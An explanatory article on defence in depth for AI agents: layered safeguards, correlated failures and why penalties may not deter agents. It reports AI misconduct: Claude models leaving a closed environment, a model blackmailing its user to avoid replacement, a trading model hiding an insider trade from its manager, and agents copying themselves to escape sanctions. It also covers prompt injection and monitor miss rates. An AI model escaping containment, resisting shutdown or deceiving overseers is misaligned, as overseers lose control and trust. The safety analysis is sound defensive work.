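# Defence in depth for AI agents that fines and social sanctions do not deter

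## AI agents, their safeguards and the role of deterrence

Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards at once, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Engineers developed the idea for nuclear reactors, and organisations now apply it to AI agents, which are systems in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. An agent may write code, send email or change records with little supervision, so the organisation that deploys it limits what it can reach, monitors what it does and reserves some decisions for people. Companies put similar limits on their employees, but the threat of a fine, dismissal or a ruined reputation also deters employees, and it is far from clear that any such threat works on an agent. If it does not, organisations have to rely more on the other safeguards, and it matters a great deal whether those safeguards fail together.

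### How an agent acts, and how it does harm

In an AI agent, a language model picks the steps that a programmer would write out in an ordinary program. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrids of AI models and traditional software. The model receives a task, makes a plan and calls a tool. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next call. Retrieval tools only collect information, for instance by searching the web or reading a file. Execution tools make changes, such as writing files, sending emails or running commands. Each step that the agent proposes or takes is an action, and the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets what it may do is its operator. Agents are useful because nobody has to write out the steps beforehand, but this also means that nobody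 has checked the steps before the agent runs.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to clean up a test database full of leftover tables from old trials. The agent runs on the engineer's machine, where it can also reach the production database, which holds the company's live customer records, because a configuration file contains the address and password. The agent needs to delete tables to do its job, but the same command sent to the production database would delete customer data, and very little in the command's text shows which database it will affect.

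Engineers at the AI company Anthropic, in *How we contain Claude across products*, an account of the safeguards around the company's Claude models, trace harm to three sources:

- **Misuse by the user.** Out of malice or carelessness, a person directs the agent to do something harmful. The engineer names the wrong database, say, or tells the agent to skip a backup check that slows the job down.
- **Misbehaviour by the model.** The agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. It might fail to log in to the test database, come across the production password and use that to finish the job.
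- **Outside attackers.** Someone attacks the software around the agent by conventional means, or uses prompt injection: text in the agent's input that makes it follow someone other than its operator or user. A line of text in one of the old test records could carry such an instruction.

In the experience of Anthropic's engineers, weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The engineers have seen Claude models leave a closed environment to complete a task.

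The three sources also differ in who could be punished. A careless engineer can be fired and an attacker can be imprisoned if the police identify them, but when the model misbehaves, no person chose the act.

### Four safeguards

Permissions are software-enforced rules that limit the actions, data or credentials an agent may use. The company could give the agent a database account that works only on the test system, or one that can read production records but cannot change them. Anthropic's engineers say that an operator can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production. But when a job needs a forbidden step, somebody has to widen the permission, and may well forget to narrow it again.

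A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. The agent could work on the test database inside a sandbox with no network route to production and no access to the file that holds the password. An egress control, often part of the sandbox, limits where data can be sent, so an agent that obtained customer records could not send them to an outside address. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, describes sandboxing as an effective way to limit harm, with the drawback that some agents are useful only if they can act on the outside world.

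Monitors are programs, often models themselves, that watch an agent's actions and flag or stop some of them. A monitor on the engineer's machine might detect that a delete command is heading for the production address and halt it. Some monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. A model judge is a language model that an operator asks to decide whether a proposed action should go ahead. Bengio and colleagues find monitoring versatile and often effective against accidental harm, but less dependable against attacks tuned to defeat it.

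Review is a person's decision on an action, before or after it takes effect. For example, the engineer might have to confirm each deletion. Review can prevent an irreversible action only if it comes first, since a reviewer who reads the log the next morning can only learn that the customer table is gone. Presumably for this reason, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes mandatory human review of irreversible actions in its minimal set of defences for agents in production. However, people are not consistently reliable reviewers. Bengio and colleagues note that decisions often come too fast for a person to take part, and that reviewers tend to trust an automated system more than it deserves, which is known as automation bias.

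These four safeguards can also be divided into deterministic and probabilistic ones. A deterministic safeguard applies a fixed rule, so it treats the same action the same way every time. Permissions and sandboxes are usually deterministic. A probabilistic safeguard estimates whether an action is harmful and misses some fraction of harmful actions, called its miss rate. Monitors and model judges are probabilistic. Human review is too, for practical purposes, since a tired engineer may approve an action they would have refused when rested. Anthropic reports that the model that approves or blocks commands in its coding agent, Claude Code, lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. An operator who wants to catch more overstepping will usually have to block more harmless commands.

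Deterministic safeguards are not necessarily more reliable than probabilistic ones, because a badly designed or misapplied rule gives the same wrong answer every time. If a rule allows deletions on any database labelled "test", and someone has put that label on a production copy, the rule will allow every deletion there. A monitor that reads the table names might catch the mistake. The advantage of a deterministic boundary is that its protection does not depend on a guess about intent. If the production password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whether the problem started with the engineer, the model or an attacker.

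### From reactors to agents

"Defence in depth" began as a military term. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces it in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug successive trench lines to keep an enemy from breaking through. During the Second World War, the builders of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense". The reactors had shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a backup to the backup shutdown system. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, reasoned that the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed. The NRC (2016) treats this passage as central to the concept. The phrase itself seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, again at Hanford.

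By 1996, when an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency published *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, the lines of defence had become five levels, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails. Careful design and construction should prevent abnormal operation. Control and surveillance systems catch the deviations that occur anyway. Safety systems handle the accidents that designers planned for, and accident management limits severe accidents beyond those. Emergency response outside the plant deals with any large radioactive release. For the database, the rough equivalents are an account that works only on the test system, a monitor, an automatic stop, a backup for restoring the records, and a plan for telling customers.

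Two conditions in the IAEA report also apply to agents, and operators could easily neglect both. First, the levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. The advisory group singled out fires, floods and earthquakes because a single such event can cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. Second, having several levels does not justify running the plant with one missing. By the same reasoning, having a good monitor does not justify leaving the production password on the machine.

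Most people's picture of layered defence now comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese, but with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Reason attributed the holes to two causes: active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and latent conditions, which are weaknesses left by earlier design and management decisions that may lie dormant for years. In the example, the delete command would be the active failure, and the latent condition would be the password that somebody saved in a configuration file long before the agent was deployed.

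The Swiss cheese model fits AI agents badly in one respect, because it assumes that the holes in its layers line up by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explicitly contrasts this randomness with deliberate action. An attacker looks for holes, and a capable AI agent does too, in a sense, when it keeps trying routes until one completes the task.

AI safety researchers have nonetheless widely adopted the idea. Bengio and colleagues call defence in depth a core principle of risk management and observe that the limits of individual safeguards may make it necessary for preventing certain harms, though their report makes no specific policy recommendations. They define it in terms of "independent" layers, and the protection gained from adding layers depends heavily on that independence. Failures are independent when one safeguard's miss does not make another's more likely. The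 joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that every safeguard lets through, is then the product of the individual miss rates and can be very small. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. For instance, if the agent and its monitor run on the same model, both may misread the same server name. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that layers which all fail under the same conditions protect no better than one.

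### What controls on people take for granted

Deterrence works when a person refrains from an act because they expect a penalty, or sanction, which may be legal, financial or social. Prevention makes an act impossible, or stops it before it takes effect, whatever the actor expects.

Everyday security relies heavily on deterrence. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson observes that it is easy to break into a house or steal from a shop, and that people live with this because security depends on value, locks and punishment together. A would-be thief weighs the gain against the severity of the punishment multiplied by the probability of suffering it. In the slides for a talk of the same name, Lampson (2016) asks only for locks that keep break-ins infrequent, and for police and courts that catch and punish burglars often enough. Stronger locks cost money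 and get in the way of daily life.

Offices work in much the same way. A company may give a database engineer the production password and an instruction to leave production alone during tests. The instruction is a weak safeguard by itself. Engineers follow it because they could lose their jobs, be sued or lose their colleagues' respect, and because most of them have no wish to destroy customer records. The company also reads the access logs now and then, and knowing that it might do so is part of why engineers comply.

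An agent given the password and the instruction has no salary or career to lose. The instruction still has some effect, because developers train models to follow instructions. But Anthropic's engineers say that instructions and training shape only what an agent tends to do, not what it is able to do. The logs still help the company find out what happened and repair it, but they lose any deterrent effect they had, unless experiments show that agents respond to penalties.

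That leaves prevention, along with measures such as backups that limit the damage when prevention fails. People can still be penalised, including the operator who left the password exposed, though it may be hard to say who should answer for a given harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international scientific exchange, describes responsibility for agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can ensure an agent's reliability alone. The full *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, beginning with least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs, and ending with human oversight. None of the ten headings concerns a penalty for the agent, although traceable identity and auditability would help find the person to hold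 responsible.

Safety engineering for such agents can build on existing work. Reason contrasted the Swiss cheese model with the person approach, which tries to reduce error through discipline, threats of litigation, and "naming, blaming, and shaming". He thought the person approach worked poorly even for people, because most unsafe acts are not egregious; in aviation maintenance, some 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless. He proposed changing the conditions under which people work instead, which does not depend on the actor fearing anything. However, Reason was writing about mistakes and Lampson about thieves, and an agent that deliberately works around a restriction is not quite like either. Reason also counted the timely adjustments of experienced staff among a system's most important safeguards. An operator who replaces those staff with agents loses some of that protection as well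 as the deterrence.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can partly answer whether layered safeguards can make up for the lack of deterrence. It can show how much protection the layers give if they fail independently, or when a penalty should change behaviour, but not whether real safeguards or agents meet those assumptions. Legal argument can establish who might have to pay for an agent's harm, but is less useful for judging whether that liability would change how the agent acts. Published designs show which safeguards companies combined and why, though the explanation usually comes from the company selling the product.

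Controlled experiments come closest to a direct answer. Researchers can test several safeguards on the same harmful actions and count how often they fail together, or vary a penalty while holding the task fixed. However, the tasks are artificial, and Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly tell tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Data from deployed agents avoids that problem and shows how often people approve actions and what monitors stop in ordinary work, but it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. Incident reports can show, sometimes in great detail, which layers failed in a particular case, but they are a poor basis for estimating rates because attempts stopped by a later layer are seldom reported.

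## The theory of layered safeguards and shared failures

If a monitor and an engineer review the same actions and each misses 10% of the harmful ones, 1% of the harmful actions should get past both, provided their failures are independent. Without that assumption, the share could be anything from 0% to 10%. Reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for redundant software, and much of their theory also applies to the safeguards around AI agents.

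### The product rule and correlation

With m₁, m₂ and so on as the miss rates of the layers, the product rule for independent failures is:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

If safeguards fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is the product of their individual failure rates, which shrinks quickly as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the joint failure rate stays at 10%, and the single technique is the better choice.

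Real safeguards presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, a correlation coefficient, φ, covers the cases in between:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

φ is the ordinary correlation between two layers' records, in which each layer gets a 1 for every harmful action it misses and a 0 for every one it stops. φ is zero if the layers fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same actions and negative if they tend to miss different ones. For the monitor and the engineer, p₁p₂ is 1% and the square root is 9%. At φ = 0.4, the joint miss rate is 1% + 0.4 × 9% = 4.6%, so the engineer misses 46% of the actions that the monitor has already missed.

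Two layers can have a low φ even when the weaker one adds no protection. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of safeguards for agent actions, gives a formula for the maximum φ when two layers have different miss rates. If one layer misses 1% of harmful actions and the other misses 20%, the maximum is only about 0.2. At that value, the weaker layer misses every harmful action that the stronger one misses.

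### How uneven difficulty causes shared failures

Two safeguards can fail together even if separate teams built them without communicating. Research on N-version programming explains why. In this technique, several teams each write their own version of a program, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. Cost largely confined the technique to safety-critical systems, but people have started experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply.

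Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers and asked what share of their programs would fail on each input. Call that share θ. It is close to zero on an easy input and much higher on a hard one. A program picked at random fails with a probability p, which is the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs picked separately both fail on a given input with probability θ², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ². An average of squares exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance, which gives:

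joint failure rate = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Any variation in difficulty makes the programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if no programmer has copied another's mistake. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% that the product rule predicts.

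With safeguards, the inputs are harmful actions and the effect can be far larger. Suppose that nine harmful actions in ten are fairly obvious, and each layer misses 2% of them. Each layer misses 80% of the remaining tenth, perhaps because nothing in a delete command shows which database it will reach. Overall, each layer misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80% = 9.8%. Two layers together miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.8², or 6.4%, when the product rule predicts 1.0%. Further layers of the same kind help only slowly:

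| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with uneven difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 0.96% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.0009% | 3.3% |
| 10 | under 0.00000001% | 1.1% |

Ten of these layers do slightly worse than two independent ones. Almost everything that gets through comes from the hard tenth of actions, so an operator would gain more from adding one safeguard that handles those actions well than from adding several that do not.

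Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they assumed a pattern they considered reasonable. With programs that each failed about twice in 10,000 cases, the system needed seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently.

Their programs voted, whereas a safeguard can usually block an action by itself. Adding a judge to a panel of model judges cannot raise the joint miss rate if any judge can block an action, but it can if the majority decides, because a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict on actions that most judges get wrong. In the example above, three judges would miss about 9.1% of harmful actions if they voted by majority, hardly better than one judge alone, and 5.1% if each had a veto. Giving each judge a veto also blocks more harmless actions.

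The model describes the average over all pairs of programs that might have been written. A particular pair can do better than this average, and might even never fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the risk of joint failure varies between inputs, and the same doubt applies to φ.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that defenders still have to reason in probabilities when attackers choose their actions deliberately, because defenders don't know what attacks will come or when. They accept that the probabilities change once an attacker finds a hole and starts to exploit it intensively. In the example, an attacker who has learned to stick to the hard tenth would get past both layers 64% of the time instead of 6.4%. An agent that keeps trying routes until one works could also drift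 towards the hard tenth, even if nobody intends harm.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To be accepted, it had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already undergone several million tests.

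Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. The test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence with 99% confidence.

The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so local teaching does not explain the overlap. Some of these faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and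 the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which is what Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. Alternatively, compilers and routine tests may catch the idiosyncratic mistakes and leave the shared ones. If this second possibility also holds for agents, testing and repairing each safeguard on its own would lower its miss rate but make its remaining misses overlap more with those of the other safeguards.

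The experiment covered one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and the pair defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that redundancy may improve reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Littlewood and Strigini, reviewing experiments of this kind, add that the multi-version systems were still much more reliable on average than single programs.

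### Safeguards that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee drew all their programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for programs that teams had developed by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes:

joint failure rate = p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

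Unlike a variance, the covariance between how hard inputs are for one method and how hard they are for another can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that this covariance determines whether the pair does better or worse than it would with independent failures.

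The layer from the earlier example could be paired with one that misses only 2% of the hard tenth of harmful actions but 10.7% of the rest. The new layer also misses 9.8% overall, so testing each layer alone would show no difference between them. Yet the mixed pair misses about 0.35% of harmful actions, while two layers of the original kind miss 6.4%. A monitor and a database permission might complement each other in this way. The permission blocks every deletion on the production database, even when the command looks harmless. It does not block harmful deletions in the test database, but the monitor might catch those.

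According to Littlewood and Strigini, designers who merely keep two systems separate can hope for independent failures at best, and any remaining common influence, even receiving the same inputs, will push the correlation between failures above zero. Designers who force the systems to use different methods may do better. For defence in depth, they recommend "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. An operator choosing a second safeguard should therefore consider what the first one misses as well as each candidate's overall miss rate. Yang's data on agents fit this advice, since the misses of two model judges overlapped heavily, while those of a rule-based layer and a judge hardly overlapped.

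Diversity also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping teams apart would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that guards against mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure due to software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diversity, but they found too little published data to say how much diversity had contributed to this record.

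### Common causes and the beta factor

Layers can also fail together because of a single event. If a monitor and a model judge both depend on the same cloud service, an outage may disable both. Engineers often describe common-cause failures with a beta factor, β. Yang defines it as the probability, when one channel fails, that a common cause takes out the others too. For two layers with the same miss rate p, a simple version of the calculation is:

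joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

The first term covers failures from the common cause, and the second covers independent failures that coincide. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the terms are 0.1% and about 0.008%, so the total is roughly eleven times the 0.01% that the product rule gives. A third layer exposed to the same common cause would nearly eliminate the second term but leave the first unchanged. The operator would do better to address the common cause, for example by running the monitor on a different service or making the agent stop whenever the monitor does not respond.

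Uneven difficulty and common causes are related ideas. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* explains that components fail together because their chance of failure varies between operating environments, much as a program's varies between inputs. Heat that strains one component, for example, also strains an identical one. Here too, deliberately different components could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

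β does not say which events are responsible, and someone still has to estimate it. Engineers can draw on experience with similar equipment, but AI agents are too new to offer much of that.

### When people rely on the other layers

The calculations so far treat miss rates as fixed, but adding a layer in an organisation can change them because people respond to it. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can backfire. Extra components may introduce shared errors, people may shirk because they expect someone else to catch the problem, and the organisation may become overconfident and take more risks.

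Suppose an engineer who would miss 10% of harmful actions alone pays less attention once a monitor is in place and now misses 40%. If the monitor misses 10%, the joint miss rate is 4% instead of 1%, even if the failures are independent. That is still lower than the 10% without a monitor. But if the operator feels reassured and gives the agent three times as many risky jobs, twelve harmful actions will get through for every ten that did without the monitor. Automation bias would also raise the engineer's miss rate.

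The evidence for overconfidence is partly anecdotal. Johnston (2009), in *Security in Depth*, recalls at least two dozen occasions, some at nuclear facilities, when a security manager saw a simple attack succeed and heard about an inexpensive remedy. The manager immediately replied that the organisation had multiple layers of security. These are one assessor's recollections, and they don't show how often managers accepted the remedy.

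### Shared failures among AI safety techniques

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making AI models themselves safer. They did not consider monitors or other controls outside the model. They rated each technique against seven conditions in which it might fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, or collusion between models.

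The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share almost all their failure conditions. They are reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three fine-tune a model after its general training and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Combining them may therefore give little more protection than using one.

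Dung and Mai were more hopeful about pairing debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Collusion does not undermine it, but a model that learned to deceive early in training might fool it. Under Littlewood and Miller's formula, complementary techniques like these make a good pair, if developers can make them work together.

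The ratings are rough, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table rates iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker models, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. Yes-or-no ratings are also not enough to calculate the correlation between failures, which depends on how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it.

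Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the calculation for independent layers to safeguards more like those around an AI agent. Their example is an insurance company's assistant that answers staff questions from policy documents and claims files. They assign each layer a probability of stopping each type of problem. These probabilities are illustrative, so the results show how the layers combine but don't measure how well any product works.

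When a user types a prompt injection directly, the model refuses 60% of attempts, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. The product of the three miss rates, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, is 6.0%. If the injection arrives inside a retrieved document, the same layers let through 42%, largely because the input filter does not read retrieved text. A quarantine, in which a separate model with no permissions reads the untrusted documents, reduces that to 4.2%. When the assistant retrieves a file that the user has no right to see, all three original layers miss it every time, and only access control on the documents helps, cutting the miss rate to 2%. Describing this assistant as having three layers of protection is therefore misleading, because none of them works against unauthorised retrieval. The two filters also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

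Darapaneni and colleagues also describe how the independence assumption fails. A judge from the same model family as the assistant may fail on the same input, and two filters may both fail to parse Telugu written in another script. A successful attack through the channel between the quarantined model and the main one would reduce the quarantine to a single layer. The individual miss rates would not reveal any of these overlaps. If the failures of the model and its two filters overlapped completely, the combined miss rate would rise from 6.0% to 30%, the miss rate of the best single layer.

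### Why the correlation has to be measured

Theory cannot determine how strongly failures are correlated in a given system, because the formulas for the joint miss rate take φ, β or the pattern of difficulty as inputs. Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct", and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the actual dependence, which is hard.

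Assuming that safeguards fail independently is tempting partly because it reduces the testing required. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. An operator who wanted that assurance for two safeguards together would need to test 4,600 harmful actions and have at least one safeguard stop each of them. If the operator could assume independence, each safeguard could miss up to about 3.2% of harmful actions, and fewer than 150 tests of each without a miss would support that, about 4,300 fewer tests in total.

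Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in life-critical software, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. Operators of AI agents can test the assumption more easily because their safeguards fail far more often. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions, a test with 500 such actions should produce about 5 joint misses if the misses are independent and about 23 if their correlation is φ = 0.4, a difference that would be hard to overlook.

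The result of such a test holds only for a similar mix of actions. Littlewood and colleagues note that the measured reliability of software can likewise change from one user or installation to another. In the earlier example, if hard cases rose from one in ten harmful actions to one in five, the joint miss rate of the two layers would double from 6.4% to 12.8%, even if neither safeguard changed.

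## The theory of deterrence and why it may not apply to AI agents

A joint miss rate is the share of attempted harmful actions that get past all the safeguards. Deterrence reduces the number of attempts. If an organisation's safeguards together miss 1% of harmful actions and its staff attempt ten a year, one gets through every ten years on average. If nothing deters the attempts and there are 1,000 a year, the same safeguards let through an average of ten a year. An operator who replaces staff with AI agents therefore needs to know whether penalties would deter the agents too.

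### How penalties deter people

The standard economic account comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker treated crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. The expected utility of an offence is:

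EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value that the person puts on each outcome. For someone who is indifferent to risk and would gain nothing by doing something else, the formula implies that the penalty deters the act when p × f exceeds Y.

Suppose a database engineer is tempted to skip a backup check before deleting some tables. Skipping it saves an afternoon, worth $300 to the engineer, but the company fires anyone it catches, and losing the job would cost the engineer $50,000. If the company audits one deletion in ten, the expected penalty is $5,000, so the engineer does the check. Auditing a tenth of deletions can therefore prevent nearly all of the shortcuts.

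The simple rule treats the probability and severity of punishment as interchangeable. Becker pointed out that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly, because catching people is expensive. However, people with judicial experience commonly believed that probability mattered more, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States supported this view. Becker's formula is consistent with this if offenders like taking risks.

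The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed later evidence in 2013 and also concluded, in *Deterrence*, that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his review by the research agency of the US Department of Justice, calls certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". A programme in Richmond, Virginia, that threatened much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. Offending in Florida did not fall detectably when young people turned 18 and faced the harsher adult courts. By contrast, when researchers roughly doubled police patrols at randomly chosen high-crime locations, calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

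Severity still matters to some extent, because being caught has to lead to something unpleasant. Nagin describes an experiment in which people paid their overdue fines when the alternative was a short but nearly certain stay in jail. Much of the unpleasantness can be informal. Someone who is arrested may lose the respect of friends and family or their standing at work, and these losses can be far worse than the legal penalty.

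Nagin also thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops people from attempting it, and less by arresting them afterwards. Monitoring at work plausibly has the same effect. An operator who looks only at what a monitor catches will therefore underestimate how much it contributes with human staff, and may overestimate how well it will work with agents.

### Whether AI agents meet the conditions

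Deterrence depends on conditions that are easy to take for granted in people. The actor must value something that a penalty can take away, and must foresee losing it. If the threat relies on past punishments, the actor must remember them or at least know about them. The actor must also be unable to escape the penalty by taking on a new identity.

Kolt (2026), in the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, observes that AI agents do not by default explicitly value money or personal freedom, though they could still value something else. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, mention a test in which a model chose to blackmail its user rather than accept being replaced. They call the test contrived because the researchers had given the model survival-like objectives and no ethical options. The test is some evidence that a model can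 act to avoid replacement when the set-up pushes it that way, but weak evidence that threatening to shut down an ordinary coding agent would make it give up an easy route to its goal.

An agent can foresee a penalty in the limited sense that it can read about one in its instructions, but it is less clear whether this affects its choices. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model working as a stock trader traded on an insider tip, even though it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), an earlier version of their article, they remark that most people would see that they should do what management says if they want to keep their jobs, but that this is not obvious to a language model.

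An agent also fails to foresee a penalty when it doesn't recognise the action as wrong. Kolt argues that the usual problem with human agents is motivation, whereas with AI agents it is often competence. An agent that mistakes the production database for the test database, or forwards confidential files because of a prompt injection, has no reason to expect a penalty, because as far as it can tell it is doing its job. Raising the penalty would make no difference. As Reason argued, the same is largely true of people's honest mistakes.

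Lack of memory is probably the least serious obstacle to deterring AI agents. Many agents start each task with no record of earlier ones unless the surrounding software keeps one. But a threat can deter people who have never been punished, and Nagin finds that going to prison either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it. An operator could list past penalties in the agent's instructions. A developer could also train a model on its past mistakes, although this would work by changing the model's tendencies, without the model having to weigh a threat.

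The problem of identity is harder to fix. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that human accountability relies on "identity friction", meaning that people cannot easily change their bodies or social relationships to avoid a sanction. An agent may be able to copy itself and obtain new credentials, which the paper compares to a business's owners setting up a "phoenix company" to escape the debts of the old one. Even without deliberate evasion, it can be hard to tell which agent did what. Dor Sarig, co-founder of a company that sells security for agents, reports in the SC Media commentary *The next insider threat doesn't have a pulse* that agents often run on shared or borrowed accounts.

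In Becker's terms, a replaceable identity lowers p, the probability of punishment. Nagin notes that the certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities, such as the chance of being caught and the chance of conviction once caught. If an operator detects half of all violations but can enforce the penalty in only one in ten of those cases, p is 5%.

It is also unclear what the operator should punish. Leibo and colleagues treat an agent as a combination of interaction history, data, tools and connecting code, built on a base model that usually comes from another company. Suppose the operator deletes an agent that skipped the backup check and starts a new one with the same model and instructions. The new agent will be about as likely to skip the check, and the deletion will not have changed its incentives.

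### Kolt's argument about enforcement

Kolt approaches the problem through the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on behalf of others, such as company directors and estate agents. The person they act for can offer incentives beforehand, monitor the work and enforce duties afterwards. All three methods were designed for humans.

Enforcement can take three forms. The simplest is to end the relationship, for instance by firing an employee or withdrawing their authority. The second is legal penalties, including fines, the loss of a professional licence and imprisonment. The third is informal sanctions, such as a damaged reputation or social stigma. All three punish misconduct after it happens, and the threat of punishment also deters it.

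Kolt thinks that all three are very difficult to apply to AI agents:

- **Ending the relationship** may be too costly if the agent does something important, such as running a process that would lose a lot of money if it stopped. A sufficiently capable agent might also resist being shut down.
- **Legal penalties** have no obvious force against an agent that does not value money or freedom. It is hard to say what fining or imprisoning it would even involve.
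- **Informal sanctions** have the same problem if the agent is insensitive to shame and to what others think of it.

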